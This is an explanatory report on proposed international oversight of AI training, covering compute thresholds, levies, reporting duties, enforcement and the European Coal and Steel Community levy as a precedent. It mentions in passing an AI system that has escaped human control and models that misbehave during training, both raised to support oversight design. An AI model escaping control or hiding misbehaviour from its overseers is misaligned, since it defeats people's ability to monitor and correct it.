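# International oversight of AI training: levies, reporting and enforcement

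## What an international overseer of AI training would do

An international overseer of AI training is a proposed body that would charge developers a levy when they train large AI models, collect records of the training and the dangers it may create, and penalise developers who do not comply. No body combined these powers for AI in early December 2026. The European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, already collect some documents from AI developers, and older institutions levy charges or carry out inspections in other industries.

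In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up two AI bodies with a lighter task than an international overseer would have. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance are meant to assess evidence and build agreement between countries (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The elements he listed include common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements, but no levy or penalties (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). In the United States, AI executives and President Trump signed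 an accord in September 2026 that names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions (Görgen, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, 2026).

### One run, from declaration to penalty

A training run is the computation in which a developer sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, using data or practice on tasks. Engineers measure the size of a run, called its training compute, in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it uses. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a five followed by 26 zeros. That run produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used over twenty times as much compute as Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020,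 so the largest runs of late 2026 are probably several times bigger, but developers seldom publish the figure.

There are two common ways to calculate the computation used in a training run. The first starts from the model's design and multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, then by six, because each parameter requires roughly two operations to process each token and four to compute the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second starts from the hardware. Suppose a developer plans to run 150,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40% of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run would use about 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the total for Grok 4.

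The overseer would be concerned with this imagined run only if it exceeded a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a duty such as reporting or payment applies. Regulators would rather go by what a model can do, but Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that people often learn this only after training, or even after release, whereas a developer has to plan its compute in advance. The number of models covered depends heavily on the threshold. On a list from about mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in EU law, and could not rule out another 22. Only two had a numerical estimate above 10²⁶, the threshold that Belfield called an emerging standard, and Epoch marked one of those two as speculative.

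A fixed threshold also catches more models every year, which is why Belfield expects it to rise. But a higher threshold could later miss models as capable as today's largest. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

The imagined run is well over either threshold, so the developer files a declaration before it starts, stating where the chips are, how much compute it plans to use, and when. Belfield describes how this duty might grow from a bare notice into a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators must produce, and eventually into a request for permission. He thinks the added burden would be small, because developers already assess risks before spending so much. That seems right for a notice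 but doubtful for a permit, because at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, each day that 150,000 chips sit idle waiting for an answer costs about $7 million.

The next step is the levy. Proposals differ on what to charge for and at what rate, though PYMNTS reports that economists and investors were taking a "compute tax" more seriously in 2026. At a rate of $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP, invented here for illustration, the developer owes about $52 million. Unlike damages, the levy is due whether or not the model ever hurts anyone. allAfrica reports that an interviewer at the November summit in Barbados asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and she agreed. That would be liability after the event, which would require a victim and a proven cause.

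The overseer could estimate the bill only roughly without the developer's help. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put the bill anywhere between $24 million and $114 million. Epoch does not apply the method to "reasoning" models, which use extra compute while answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

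After the run, the developer has to give the overseer its training log and risk documentation. The log covers the hardware, times, compute, data, settings and saved versions of the model. The risk documentation covers the model's dangers, the tests, the safeguards and any incidents. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as one run. Epoch, in its own count, does not list later versions built on the same base model separately. If an overseer copied this rule without adding the later compute to the total, developers would have an incentive to keep the declared run small and do the rest of the training afterwards.

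Suppose that the developer falsely declares 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just under a threshold of 10²⁶, and pays and files nothing. An overseer that finds out could demand the unpaid levy and a fine. Belfield argues that regulators should also halt runs that break the rules, punish the laboratory and the data centre according to their fault, and stop companies that refuse oversight from amassing advanced chips. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could restrict imports of AI from countries without certification, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air safety rules. These further measures depend on governments from the start, and so does collecting the money if the developer refuses to pay, because an international body has no police or customs officers of its own.

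### Authority, money and information

An international organisation usually gets its authority from a treaty, as ICAO did. According to the commentary *Look to the Skies*, delegates from more than 50 nations negotiated ICAO's founding convention in Chicago in late 1944, and the agency came into existence in April 1947, once enough states had ratified the convention. A treaty binds only the states that join the organisation, so states that stay out (non-parties) have no obligations to it.

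The treaty can also let the body change technical rules or rates later without new approval from every member's parliament. ICAO's standards, now in 19 annexes, have kept changing since the 1940s. Delegation matters for AI because, at fivefold growth a year, a threshold written into the treaty could be out of date before the treaty entered into force.

Some international bodies operate without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering, and Ho and colleagues note that many states outside its full membership adopt them because they see them as in their own interest. That works when compliance brings something a state wants, but a state seems less likely to volunteer its largest companies for a levy.

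Most UN organisations rely for funding on assessed contributions, the shares of the budget that member states must pay under an agreed scale. This income is fairly predictable until a large member withholds its share. Other organisations rely on donations, and the World Food Programme depends on them entirely, but donors can attach conditions or stop giving. The World Intellectual Property Organization earns most of its income from fees that companies pay to file international patent and trademark applications, and an AI overseer could likewise charge for reviewing a declaration. A fee pays for a service and should roughly match its cost. A direct levy, the rarest of the four sources, is compulsory and need not pay for any service.

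The UN's existing plans for AI money concern how to spend it. A United Nations report cites an advisory body's 2024 recommendation of a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The Barbados summit urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in poorer countries' AI capacity, according to Xinhua, but this appeal doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

Information can come from states, from firms or from the body's own inspectors. Ho and colleagues rank the options by how intrusive they are. Self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, is the least intrusive, and a register of training runs could work that way. ICAO and the International Maritime Organization go further and check whether countries have adopted the right regulations, and sometimes whether they enforce them. Detecting and inspecting large data centres would be the most intrusive option. It would partly resemble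 the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which use accounts, inspections and monitoring to detect diversion of nuclear material. Agreement gets harder at each step, because states worry that inspectors will carry secrets to their rivals and that other states will cheat anyway. Negotiators agreed on verification, meaning independent checks of what states declare, for chemical weapons but failed to do so for biological weapons.

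### Binding states or binding firms

A treaty can have an international body oversee governments and leave them to regulate companies. In aviation, ICAO sets the standards and national regulators apply them to airlines and manufacturers. Belfield proposes the same division for AI. National regulators would require notices, security measures and test results from developers, and an International AI Agency would monitor the regulators. A state without a regime certified by the agency could not import advanced chips. Under this plan, the developer of the imagined run would send its declaration to its own government. If the treaty added a levy, that government would also collect the $52 million and pass it on, and the agency would raise any shortfall with the government.

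National courts and inspectors can enforce every demand, but a government that wants its companies to win has a reason to overlook violations. Ho and colleagues cite this incentive for states to undercut each other's commitments as a reason to have international monitoring.

The alternative is a body that bills and fines developers directly. The European Coal and Steel Community, which six states founded in the 1950s, charged producers this way. The approach looks suited to AI in one respect, because there would be few payers. Belfield thinks oversight could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world. But states would still have to grant the power by treaty and let their courts enforce unpaid bills, which is more than ICAO requires of them.

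Either design lacks, above all, the consent of the United States. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the United States does not think global controls are necessary, while China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. American companies developed both of the models on Epoch's list estimated at above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a levy that bound every country except the United States would have missed them.

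### One body or several

The main argument for having one body collect the levy and oversee training is that both jobs can use the same measurement. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) compares AI governance with emissions trading, which became possible once regulators had a quantity they could measure, and proposes compute as the equivalent for AI. If the levy is charged per FLOP, the amount of compute used determines both the bill and whether the safety duties apply, and it can be calculated from chip counts, running times and average speed. Two separate bodies would each have to inspect the same data centre, and the developer would have to reveal its secrets to two sets of officials. The argument is weaker if the levy is based on something else, such as the developer's spending, because checking that would require financial accounts,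 which reveal little about safety.

A levy would also make the overseer more independent of the states whose companies it oversees. If it were funded by assessed contributions, the largest of those states could threaten to withhold payment whenever an inspection went badly.

The levy would create a different dependence, because the overseer's income would grow with the volume of training. If it halted the imagined run before it started, it would lose $52 million. At a constant rate per FLOP, its income from the largest run of each year would rise about fivefold annually. If the levy were instead a percentage of training costs, which Epoch AI (2026) finds are growing 3.5-fold a year, that income would rise 3.5-fold a year. This would matter even without corruption, because staff salaries would depend on the next year's runs. The United States had a related problem with its Atomic Energy Commission,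 which both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and Congress split it up in 1974. Belfield's agency would have a similar double role even without a levy, since he wants it to spread the benefits of AI as well as check compliance.

A treaty could remove the overseer's interest in more training by fixing its budget and sending the rest of the levy elsewhere. But whoever receives the surplus would then have that interest, and if member states set the budget each year, they would regain the leverage over the overseer that the levy was meant to remove. Fixing the budget for several years at a time would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

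Aviation offers another reason to divide the work, unrelated to revenue. According to *Look to the Skies*, pilots, airlines and manufacturers report incidents and near misses without fear that the reports will count against them in court, though regulators still punish gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If a single office read the risk documentation, calculated the levy and imposed the fines, developers would have good reason to write down as little as possible. Underreporting is probably a greater danger in AI than in aviation, because a model that misbehaves during training may leave traces only on the developer's own computers, whereas everyone can see a crash. Compute figures depend less on developers' candour, because inspectors can compare them with the number of chips in the building and the electricity it draws.

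## Proposals to tax AI training

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation that American local, state or federal governments could adopt. None of the 34 headings mentions training compute. The nearest are a cloud computing tax, which would cover training along with all other uses of rented machines, and a data tax on model makers. Most of the list concerns lost jobs, public revenue or the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, whereas people who want to tax training itself usually worry about what the resulting model could do.

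### What a levy could measure

Four bases would reach training. Their main rival is a tax on the tokens that a finished model processes for its users.

| Base | Who pays | Who holds the measurement | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | The developer | The developer and the data-centre operator | Large runs |
| Training cost | The developer | The developer's accountants | Spending, including on safety work |
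| Chips | The maker, importer or owner | Chip makers, customs offices and owners | Buying AI hardware for any purpose |
| Data | The developer | The developer alone | Large datasets |
| Inference tokens | The company selling access to the model | That company and its cloud provider | Use of finished models |

Training cost can be hard to establish, although it looks like the simplest tax base because developers already keep accounts. A developer that owns its data centres pays no market price for its compute, and one that rents from a sister company can agree on a price that minimises its tax. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, see a similar problem with a sales tax on computing time. Large firms could avoid it by building their own data centres, and a tax that also covered a firm's own machines would have to charge per unit of computing, since there would be no sale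 to take a percentage of.

Chips are easier to track than money, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that governments could tax them at manufacture or sale, or continuously. The tax would also give governments a system for tracking chips. The drawback is that the owner would owe the same amount whether the chips were used all year for one very large training run or for weather forecasts.

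A flat charge per byte of data would fall hardest on fields such as genomics and medical imaging, which use huge datasets to train small models that pose little general danger. To avoid this, the tax could be based on the amount of data multiplied by the number of parameters. Suppose that a model with a million parameters is trained on 10 terabytes of scans. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was trained on about 60 terabytes of text, at four bytes a token. Its dataset is six times as large, but its tax bill would be about 2.4 million times as large. For a text model, the usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so this tax would be close to a compute tax. It would be harder to check, however, because no outside company meters the data as a cloud provider meters chip-hours.

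### Taxing training or taxing use

Most political interest is in taxing inference, the running of a finished model to answer users. Mowshowitz was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who proposed a small tax on every API call, a request that a program sends to a language model. Slesinsky wanted to discourage people from leaving models running unsupervised in loops.

Mowshowitz thinks a tax on each call to a model targets the wrong stage. Training has a high fixed cost and each later call is cheap, so a charge per call would mostly suppress small, everyday uses with little risk. Users would also try to get more out of each call, which favours the most powerful model available. He would rather tax training runs, at a rate that rises faster than their size, because he believes the greatest danger comes from scaling up training. He also expects this tax to be easier to enforce. To tax calls, the authorities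 would have to find language models on private computers and inside companies, and even collect from an AI system that had escaped human control. Large training runs are much easier to target, and if a model later turns up in use, officials can ask whether its developer paid the tax.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax set as a percentage of the price. At a rate of 10%, the provider would owe $0.10 on tokens that it sells for $1. Packing more into each call would do less to avoid such a tax, since longer answers cost more. The tax would apply only to final consumers' use and only to AI companies above a revenue threshold. Each country would collect it on tokens billed to users there, so countries without AI companies would also receive money.

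The cloud company that runs the model would audit the token count in up to three stages. It would first do a black-box check, comparing the AI company's reported tokens with independent logs without looking inside the model. If this check failed, it would apply a norm rate, based on the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses. The last resort would be a white-box audit, in which the AI company would have to show outside auditors how the model generated its output.

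Irwin and colleagues concede that black-box checks and norm rates are still unsolved. For now, collectors would have to rely on the white-box audit, which companies are likely to resist most because it exposes their intellectual property. A company could under-report by changing how it splits text into tokens, substituting one model for another, or hiding the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. A firm that runs an open model on its own hardware would bypass the cloud company. Irwin and colleagues nevertheless rate token and FLOP taxes equally high for auditability, which seems generous to token taxes.

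Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax tokens mainly because FLOP are an unstable measure of economic value. If a company halves the compute its model needs to write the same web page, its FLOP tax halves but its token tax stays the same, and the page displaces as much human work as before. This is a good argument for a tax meant to replace lost taxes on wages. It doesn't help much if the tax is meant to charge for danger, because no tokens are sold when a developer uses a model only internally or when someone uses a stolen one. Faivre and Cen recommend taxing close to production when production itself causes harm that is hard to reverse. Irwin and colleagues would accept a combination of the two taxes.

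### Setting the rate

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that an activity causes to people other than those who carry it out. For a training run that might contribute to a disaster, the calculation is:

charge = added probability of harm × size of the harm

If a disaster would cost other people $10 trillion, the charge for a training run would be $10 million if the run adds a one-in-a-million chance of that disaster, and $1 billion if it adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance. At $2 per chip per hour, the hypothetical run from the previous section would cost $720 million in computing. The lower charge would add about 1.4% to that cost, which the developer would hardly notice, and the higher one would more than double it.

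Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. Insurers estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and Faivre and Cen call the estimates inherently speculative. The size of the harm is just as uncertain. Ten trillion dollars might be a reasonable figure for a severe pandemic or a collapse of infrastructure, but no sum could compensate for human extinction.

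A charge per FLOP is also a poor measure of the risk a developer adds. If a rival would have trained an equally capable model a month later, the first developer has added only a month of risk, plus whatever it added by contributing to the race. Developers who then catch up probably add less risk than the first, but if they use as much compute, a charge per FLOP charges them the same. It also ignores safeguards, which could make one run much less dangerous than another of the same size.

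A levy meant only to fund oversight avoids most of these problems. Faivre and Cen write that an AI tax can serve to correct harmful behaviour, redistribute gains or fund regulators, and they note that only the corrective tax needs a rate close to the marginal harm. An overseer that needed $100 million a year and expected to charge for 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP could set the rate at $50,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP without estimating the probability of any disaster.

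### A worked levy

Suppose instead that the overseer charges the previous section's invented rate of $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP, but only on compute above 10²⁶ FLOP in each run. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds the threshold by 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer owes $40 million. If the developer splits the same compute into five separate runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, it owes nothing.

That result is reasonable if the five runs produce five unrelated models and the danger comes from scale, but it is a loophole if they are five stages in training one model. A rate that rises with the size of the run makes the loophole more attractive. For example, if the charge were proportional to the square of the compute, a developer could halve its bill by splitting a run into two equal parts.

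The overseer could close the gap by adding up each firm's compute over a year. The five runs would then owe $40 million again, but so would a firm that carried out 500 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, none of them near the frontier. A developer with one run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP could also avoid paying by timing it so that half fell on each side of the new year. The rules would have to count subsidiaries and joint ventures as part of the firm, or developers would create more of them.

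Alternatively, the overseer could add up the compute behind each model. At every stage it would calculate the charge on all the training so far and subtract the charges from earlier stages. In the example, the charge would be zero for the first stage and $10 million for each of the other four, again $40 million in total. This method reflects a model's danger better, but each owner has to pass the training history to the next. A small firm that spent 10²² FLOP adapting a published model already above the threshold would owe $1,000 and have to file a return. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on any form of training could discourage this kind of useful adaptation, so the rules would probably need an exemption for small additions.

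Even at a fixed rate per FLOP, the charge would also take a larger share of computing costs as compute gets cheaper. The charge on the imagined run of 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be $42 million, or nearly 6% of its computing cost. If the next year's largest run used five times the compute at 3.5 times the cost, as Epoch AI's growth rates suggest, the charge would be about $250 million, or 10%.

### How the price of compute affects safety

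A levy makes compute more expensive, which might be expected to make AI development safer by slowing it down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model in which this is only sometimes true. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning a race, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The two outputs are:

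performance: p = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety: s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here, s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B are constants, α and β describe how quickly each output grows with compute, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If a price increase leads every developer to halve both kinds of compute, less safety work makes a disaster more likely, but a weaker system is easier to make safe. Together these effects multiply s, the odds of avoiding disaster, by 2^(θβ − α). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by about 41% when θ is 2 and fall by about 16% when θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues let the developers respond to one another and computed the outcome numerically. For two identical developers, they found that more expensive compute improves safety if and only if θ exceeds α/β.

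Whether a real levy would help therefore depends on how quickly the difficulty of safety grows with capability. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. Developers in their model also cannot enter or leave the race, so the model does not cover what happens when a levy drives one out. Exempting compute used for safety work from the levy would avoid the perverse result, but an inspector looking at a chip would struggle to tell whether it was being used for that work.

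The model's results are also a reason to be careful with discounts. When only one developer got cheaper compute, safety at first declined as the discount grew, unless θ was low. Safety approached certainty only when the discount was so large that the rival could hardly compete and the favoured developer no longer had to race. Subsidising a developer that was only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often made a disaster more likely. However, these subsidies were unconditional, and a developer that had to earn its discount through better safeguards would have a different incentive.

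### Tradable permits

A regulator can also fix the quantity of compute and let the market set the price. The World Economic Forum article that described compute as AI's equivalent of carbon emissions proposes this approach. The regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs in a given period and auction tradable permits. It would multiply each developer's permit requirement by a risk factor based on independent evaluations.

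Suppose permits sell for $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP. With a factor of 0.8, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost $40 million. With a factor of 1.5, it would need permits for 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost $75 million. A developer that improved its safeguards enough to lower its factor from 1.5 to 0.8 would save $35 million, whereas a plain levy would give it no reason to improve them. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme, and the proceeds could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that have none.

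With a cap, the regulator does not have to put a price on catastrophe, but it still has to decide how much frontier training the world should allow. The EU's carbon regulators got this wrong at first, issuing so many permits that the price crashed, although emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%. An AI market would also have few participants. If only five to ten companies needed permits, the richest could hold back a competitor by buying more than it needed. The risk factor also requires some of the judgement that counting compute was supposed to avoid, since evaluators would have to decide which safeguards warrant a factor of 0.8 and which warrant 1.5, with tens of millions of dollars at stake.

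### The economic objections

Two American think tanks have argued against compute taxes in general. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* makes four objections. Two are about whether AI will cause mass unemployment or shrink the tax base. They are aimed at people who want to replace taxes on wages, and they have little bearing on a levy that charges for danger or funds inspectors. The other two, on productivity and relocation, do apply to such a levy.

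ITIF argues that a tax would discourage firms, especially small ones, from adopting AI. It expects AI to help return US labour productivity growth to the rates of the 1960s, which often exceeded 3% a year. The Congressional Budget Office projects growth of 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects to treating computing as a vice, like smoking. It cites the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare a tax on AI computing resources to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution" and prefer taxes on final consumption.

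Both organisations are discussing a tax on AI computing in general, which the Reason Foundation expects governments to assess in tokens. A levy on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP is much narrower. The developer owes it once, before the model has any customers, so it doesn't raise the cost of producing each further answer. At 6% of computing costs, it would probably have little effect on productivity, but it would also do little to deter a dangerous run. A rate high enough to stop developers from training a model would also deprive the public of that model's benefits. Supporters who want to slow AI therefore have to accept the loss that the think tanks describe and argue that the added safety is worth it.

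Relocation is a more serious problem. ITIF argues that a tax in one country would move investment elsewhere without slowing AI worldwide, and notes that Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates already attract data centres. Training may be especially easy to move because the chips don't need to be near customers. Few developers would abandon a working data centre over a 6% levy, but a higher rate could influence where they build the next one. Faivre and Cen propose that jurisdictions coordinate, and preventing relocation is the main reason to make the levy international. A group of countries could also bar a model from their markets until its developer proved it had paid. This would extend Mowshowitz's check on models in use, but it would not cover a model that its developer never sold.

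Better algorithms would erode the levy even if every country joined. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues cite, a model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and its developer's levy will fall from $40 million to nothing. That would be a success for an environmental tax, because the developer would have used less electricity, but this levy is meant to tax danger, and the model would be just as capable. The overseer could lower the threshold each year, but the levy would then apply to more and more ordinary models.

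The World Economic Forum article itself acknowledges that the compute used to train a model does not determine how harmful it is. A small model trained on dangerous biological data could pose a greater threat than a much larger one that writes software. Faivre and Cen regard size thresholds as brittle and suggest that excess-profit taxes may suit the risks of large models better, since they fall on the firms that gain most. But these taxes do not distinguish between safe and dangerous uses either. Ramzanali also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable, so an excess-profit tax would currently collect nothing from three of the main developers, while a compute levy would charge them in the year they trained their models.

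Developers might also treat paying a levy as permission to proceed. Faivre and Cen raise this concern about harms that money cannot undo, including unsafe AI development. Pricing works well for carbon because millions of people emit it and no single tonne matters much. When a handful of companies each carry out a few very large training runs, a regulator could examine every run and forbid those that look too dangerous. A levy is therefore easier to justify as a way to fund these examinations than as a replacement for them.

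### National AI taxes in late 2026

Governments have moved towards taxing AI, but hardly at all towards taxing training. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (May 2026) described most proposals as vague. Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, wanted to charge "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data that large AI companies process, but did not specify the fraction. Pasquale Tridico, a member of parliament who had called for an AI tax across Europe, admitted he did not know how to design one.

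The American proposals became more concrete over the following months. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They also report that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. In September, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described a proposed excise tax on AI tokens that would fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Virginia's tax would raise training costs only through data centres' electricity bills, and the token tax would not affect training costs.

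Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan comes closer to a levy that funds an overseer. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies would need a public charter, and their charter fees would fund a new national authority to oversee compliance and manage testing. In late November, the plan was still a framework that nobody had introduced as a bill. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month and take control in January 2027, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form the party's AI policy would take. President Trump can still veto Democratic bills.

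Trump has proposed an AI tax with a very different aim. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reported that on 20 November he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He said that China would otherwise take all the data centres, and admitted that he had not yet told his officials about the idea. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* adds that he singled out Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland. He gave no rate or timetable and named no legal power, and IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. No such tax existed by early December. If one passed, it would depend on where a company builds, regardless of what it runs there. The tax would make it harder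 for American developers to escape a levy at home, but would also discourage them from training in countries that had joined an international scheme.

When European countries introduced digital services taxes that affected American technology companies, the United States threatened tariffs on countries that refused to withdraw them. Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure against token taxes and suggest that a coalition of countries could resist it better than a single country, as the EU did when it passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

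Even this coalition would leave collection to its members. Under the token tax, AI companies would pay the government of the country where the user is. Faivre and Cen call for coordination between tax authorities. The World Economic Forum article proposes that countries recognise one another's audits, but it does not specify whether a national or international regulator would auction the permits. None of these proposals would let an international body bill developers the way the European Coal and Steel Community billed coal and steel producers.

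## The European levy on coal and steel producers

The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), an international body, charged coal and steel producers a levy directly from 1953 to 1997. At first, its High Authority collected the levy from producers in Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. It could also demand information from them, inspect their books and fine them. In 1967 the High Authority's powers passed to the European Commission, which now oversees AI developers in the EU.

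### Why coal and steel

Coal fuelled the furnaces that made steel, and armies needed steel for guns, tanks and ships. After the Second World War, France wanted to stop German heavy industry from arming Germany again. In April 1949, six Western countries founded an international authority to supervise the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, but this control applied only to Germany. In May 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a single High Authority and inviting other countries to join. Under his plan, neither country could easily expand its steelworks for war without the other noticing.

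The six governments signed the treaty in Paris in April 1951. In its preamble, they resolved "to substitute for historic rivalries a fusion of their essential interests" (CVCE, *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, 1951). But the High Authority's everyday tasks were economic. It had to open a common market, keep it supplied and help companies modernise. It wanted production to grow, so the levy did not give it the conflict of interest that an AI overseer would face.

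The High Authority had nine members, who could not take instructions from any government. They could not have a business interest in coal or steel during their term or for three years afterwards. Their decisions bound companies directly, without new national laws. The High Authority's *Report on the Situation of the Community* (1953) described the levy as "the first European tax".

### Calculating the levy

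The High Authority could set the rate itself, up to 1%. A higher rate needed a two-thirds majority in the Council, which had one minister from each of the six governments, so at least four had to agree. The presidents of the High Authority, the Council, the Court and the parliamentary Assembly jointly approved the administrative budget, and their approval obliged the High Authority to collect the money. No single government could therefore cut off the High Authority's funding by withholding a contribution.

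In Decision 2-52, the High Authority (1952) defined the tax base as each company's tonnage multiplied by an average value per tonne. It calculated that average for each product by dividing the value of the whole Community's output by the tonnage produced. A steelworks therefore owed the same on each tonne of a product whatever price it charged, even if it sold to a sister company. An AI overseer could similarly multiply a developer's chip-hours by a standard price, so that the developer could not reduce its levy by manipulating its training costs.

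Part of steel's value comes from coal, on which producers had already paid the levy. To avoid taxing the coal twice, the High Authority deducted from each product's value the average value of the taxed materials used to make it. It then published a scale of charges per tonne, which it had to revise whenever a product's average value changed by 10%.

Suppose that a steelworks cast 100,000 tonnes of steel ingots in January 1982 and rolled them into 79,000 tonnes of finished products. The rate that year was 0.31%. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision No 3758/81/ECSC of 21 December 1981* (1981), the average value was 192.84 ECU for a tonne of ingots and 321.40 ECU for a tonne of finished products. (The ECU was the currency unit that preceded the euro.) After the deductions, the scale came to 0.51594 ECU and 0.24191 ECU per tonne:

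levy = (100,000 × 0.51594) + (79,000 × 0.24191) = 70,705 ECU

At average prices, the finished steel was worth about 25.4 million ECU, so the levy was about 0.28% of its value. Without the deductions, the levy would have been about 138,500 ECU.

Companies calculated and paid the levy monthly. Under Decision 3-52 of the High Authority (1952), each company reported its previous month's output to a Levy Office by the 20th and paid on the 25th, into a High Authority account in its own country. A company that missed the deadline owed a surcharge of 1% from the fifth day of the next month and another 1% for each further month. The treaty allowed surcharges of up to 5% a quarter. By 1975, the Commission had exempted the smallest producers from the levy, much as a compute threshold exempts small training runs. The European Commission's *Decision No 1272/75/ECSC of the Commission of 16 May 1975* (1975)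 also excused them from monthly returns on crude steel.

### Rates and revenue

The rate rose quickly in the first six months and then mostly fell. The main steps, from CVCE's *Changes in the ECSC levy rate (1953–2002)*, were:

| From | Rate |
|---|---|
| January 1953 | 0.30% |
| July 1953 | 0.90% |
| July 1955 | 0.70% |
| January 1956 | 0.45% |
| July 1962 | 0.20% |
| July 1967 | 0.30% |
| January 1980 | 0.31% |
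| January 1991 | 0.29% |
| January 1997 | 0.17% |
| January 1998 | 0% |

The levy raised $43 million in its first 13 months, based on the country totals in CVCE's *The ECSC levy (1 January 1953 to 31 January 1954)* (2013). German companies paid 47% of this and French companies, including those in the Saar, paid 30%. The High Authority had only 280 staff at the start of 1953, so the levy raised far more than it needed for its payroll. Maufort's *The resources of the ECSC* explains that the High Authority was building up a reserve. For 1982, the Commission expected the levy to raise 140 million ECU.

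The levy's base followed prices, so revenue could keep up with inflation without a political fight over the rate. Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament, gives the charge on a tonne of British coal as 0.088 ECU in 1976 and 0.197 ECU in 1982, although the rate rose only from 0.29% to 0.31%. Under the same rule, the charge per FLOP for AI would fall as compute got cheaper, so the levy would stay a constant share of computing costs.

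The ECSC's rates were very low, though. Their highest level, applied to the computing cost of the imagined training run, would come to $6.5 million, less than a sixth of the levy in the earlier example. The ECSC is therefore good evidence that companies will pay a small levy to an international body, but it offers little evidence about a levy large enough to change what they build.

### Records, inspections and fines

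Article 47 of the treaty let the High Authority collect any information it needed for its work and have it checked. Its inspectors had the same powers in each country as that country's tax officials. The High Authority could also require companies to submit their investment plans in advance and then issue an opinion on them, which is probably the closest parallel in the ECSC to declaring a training run before it starts.

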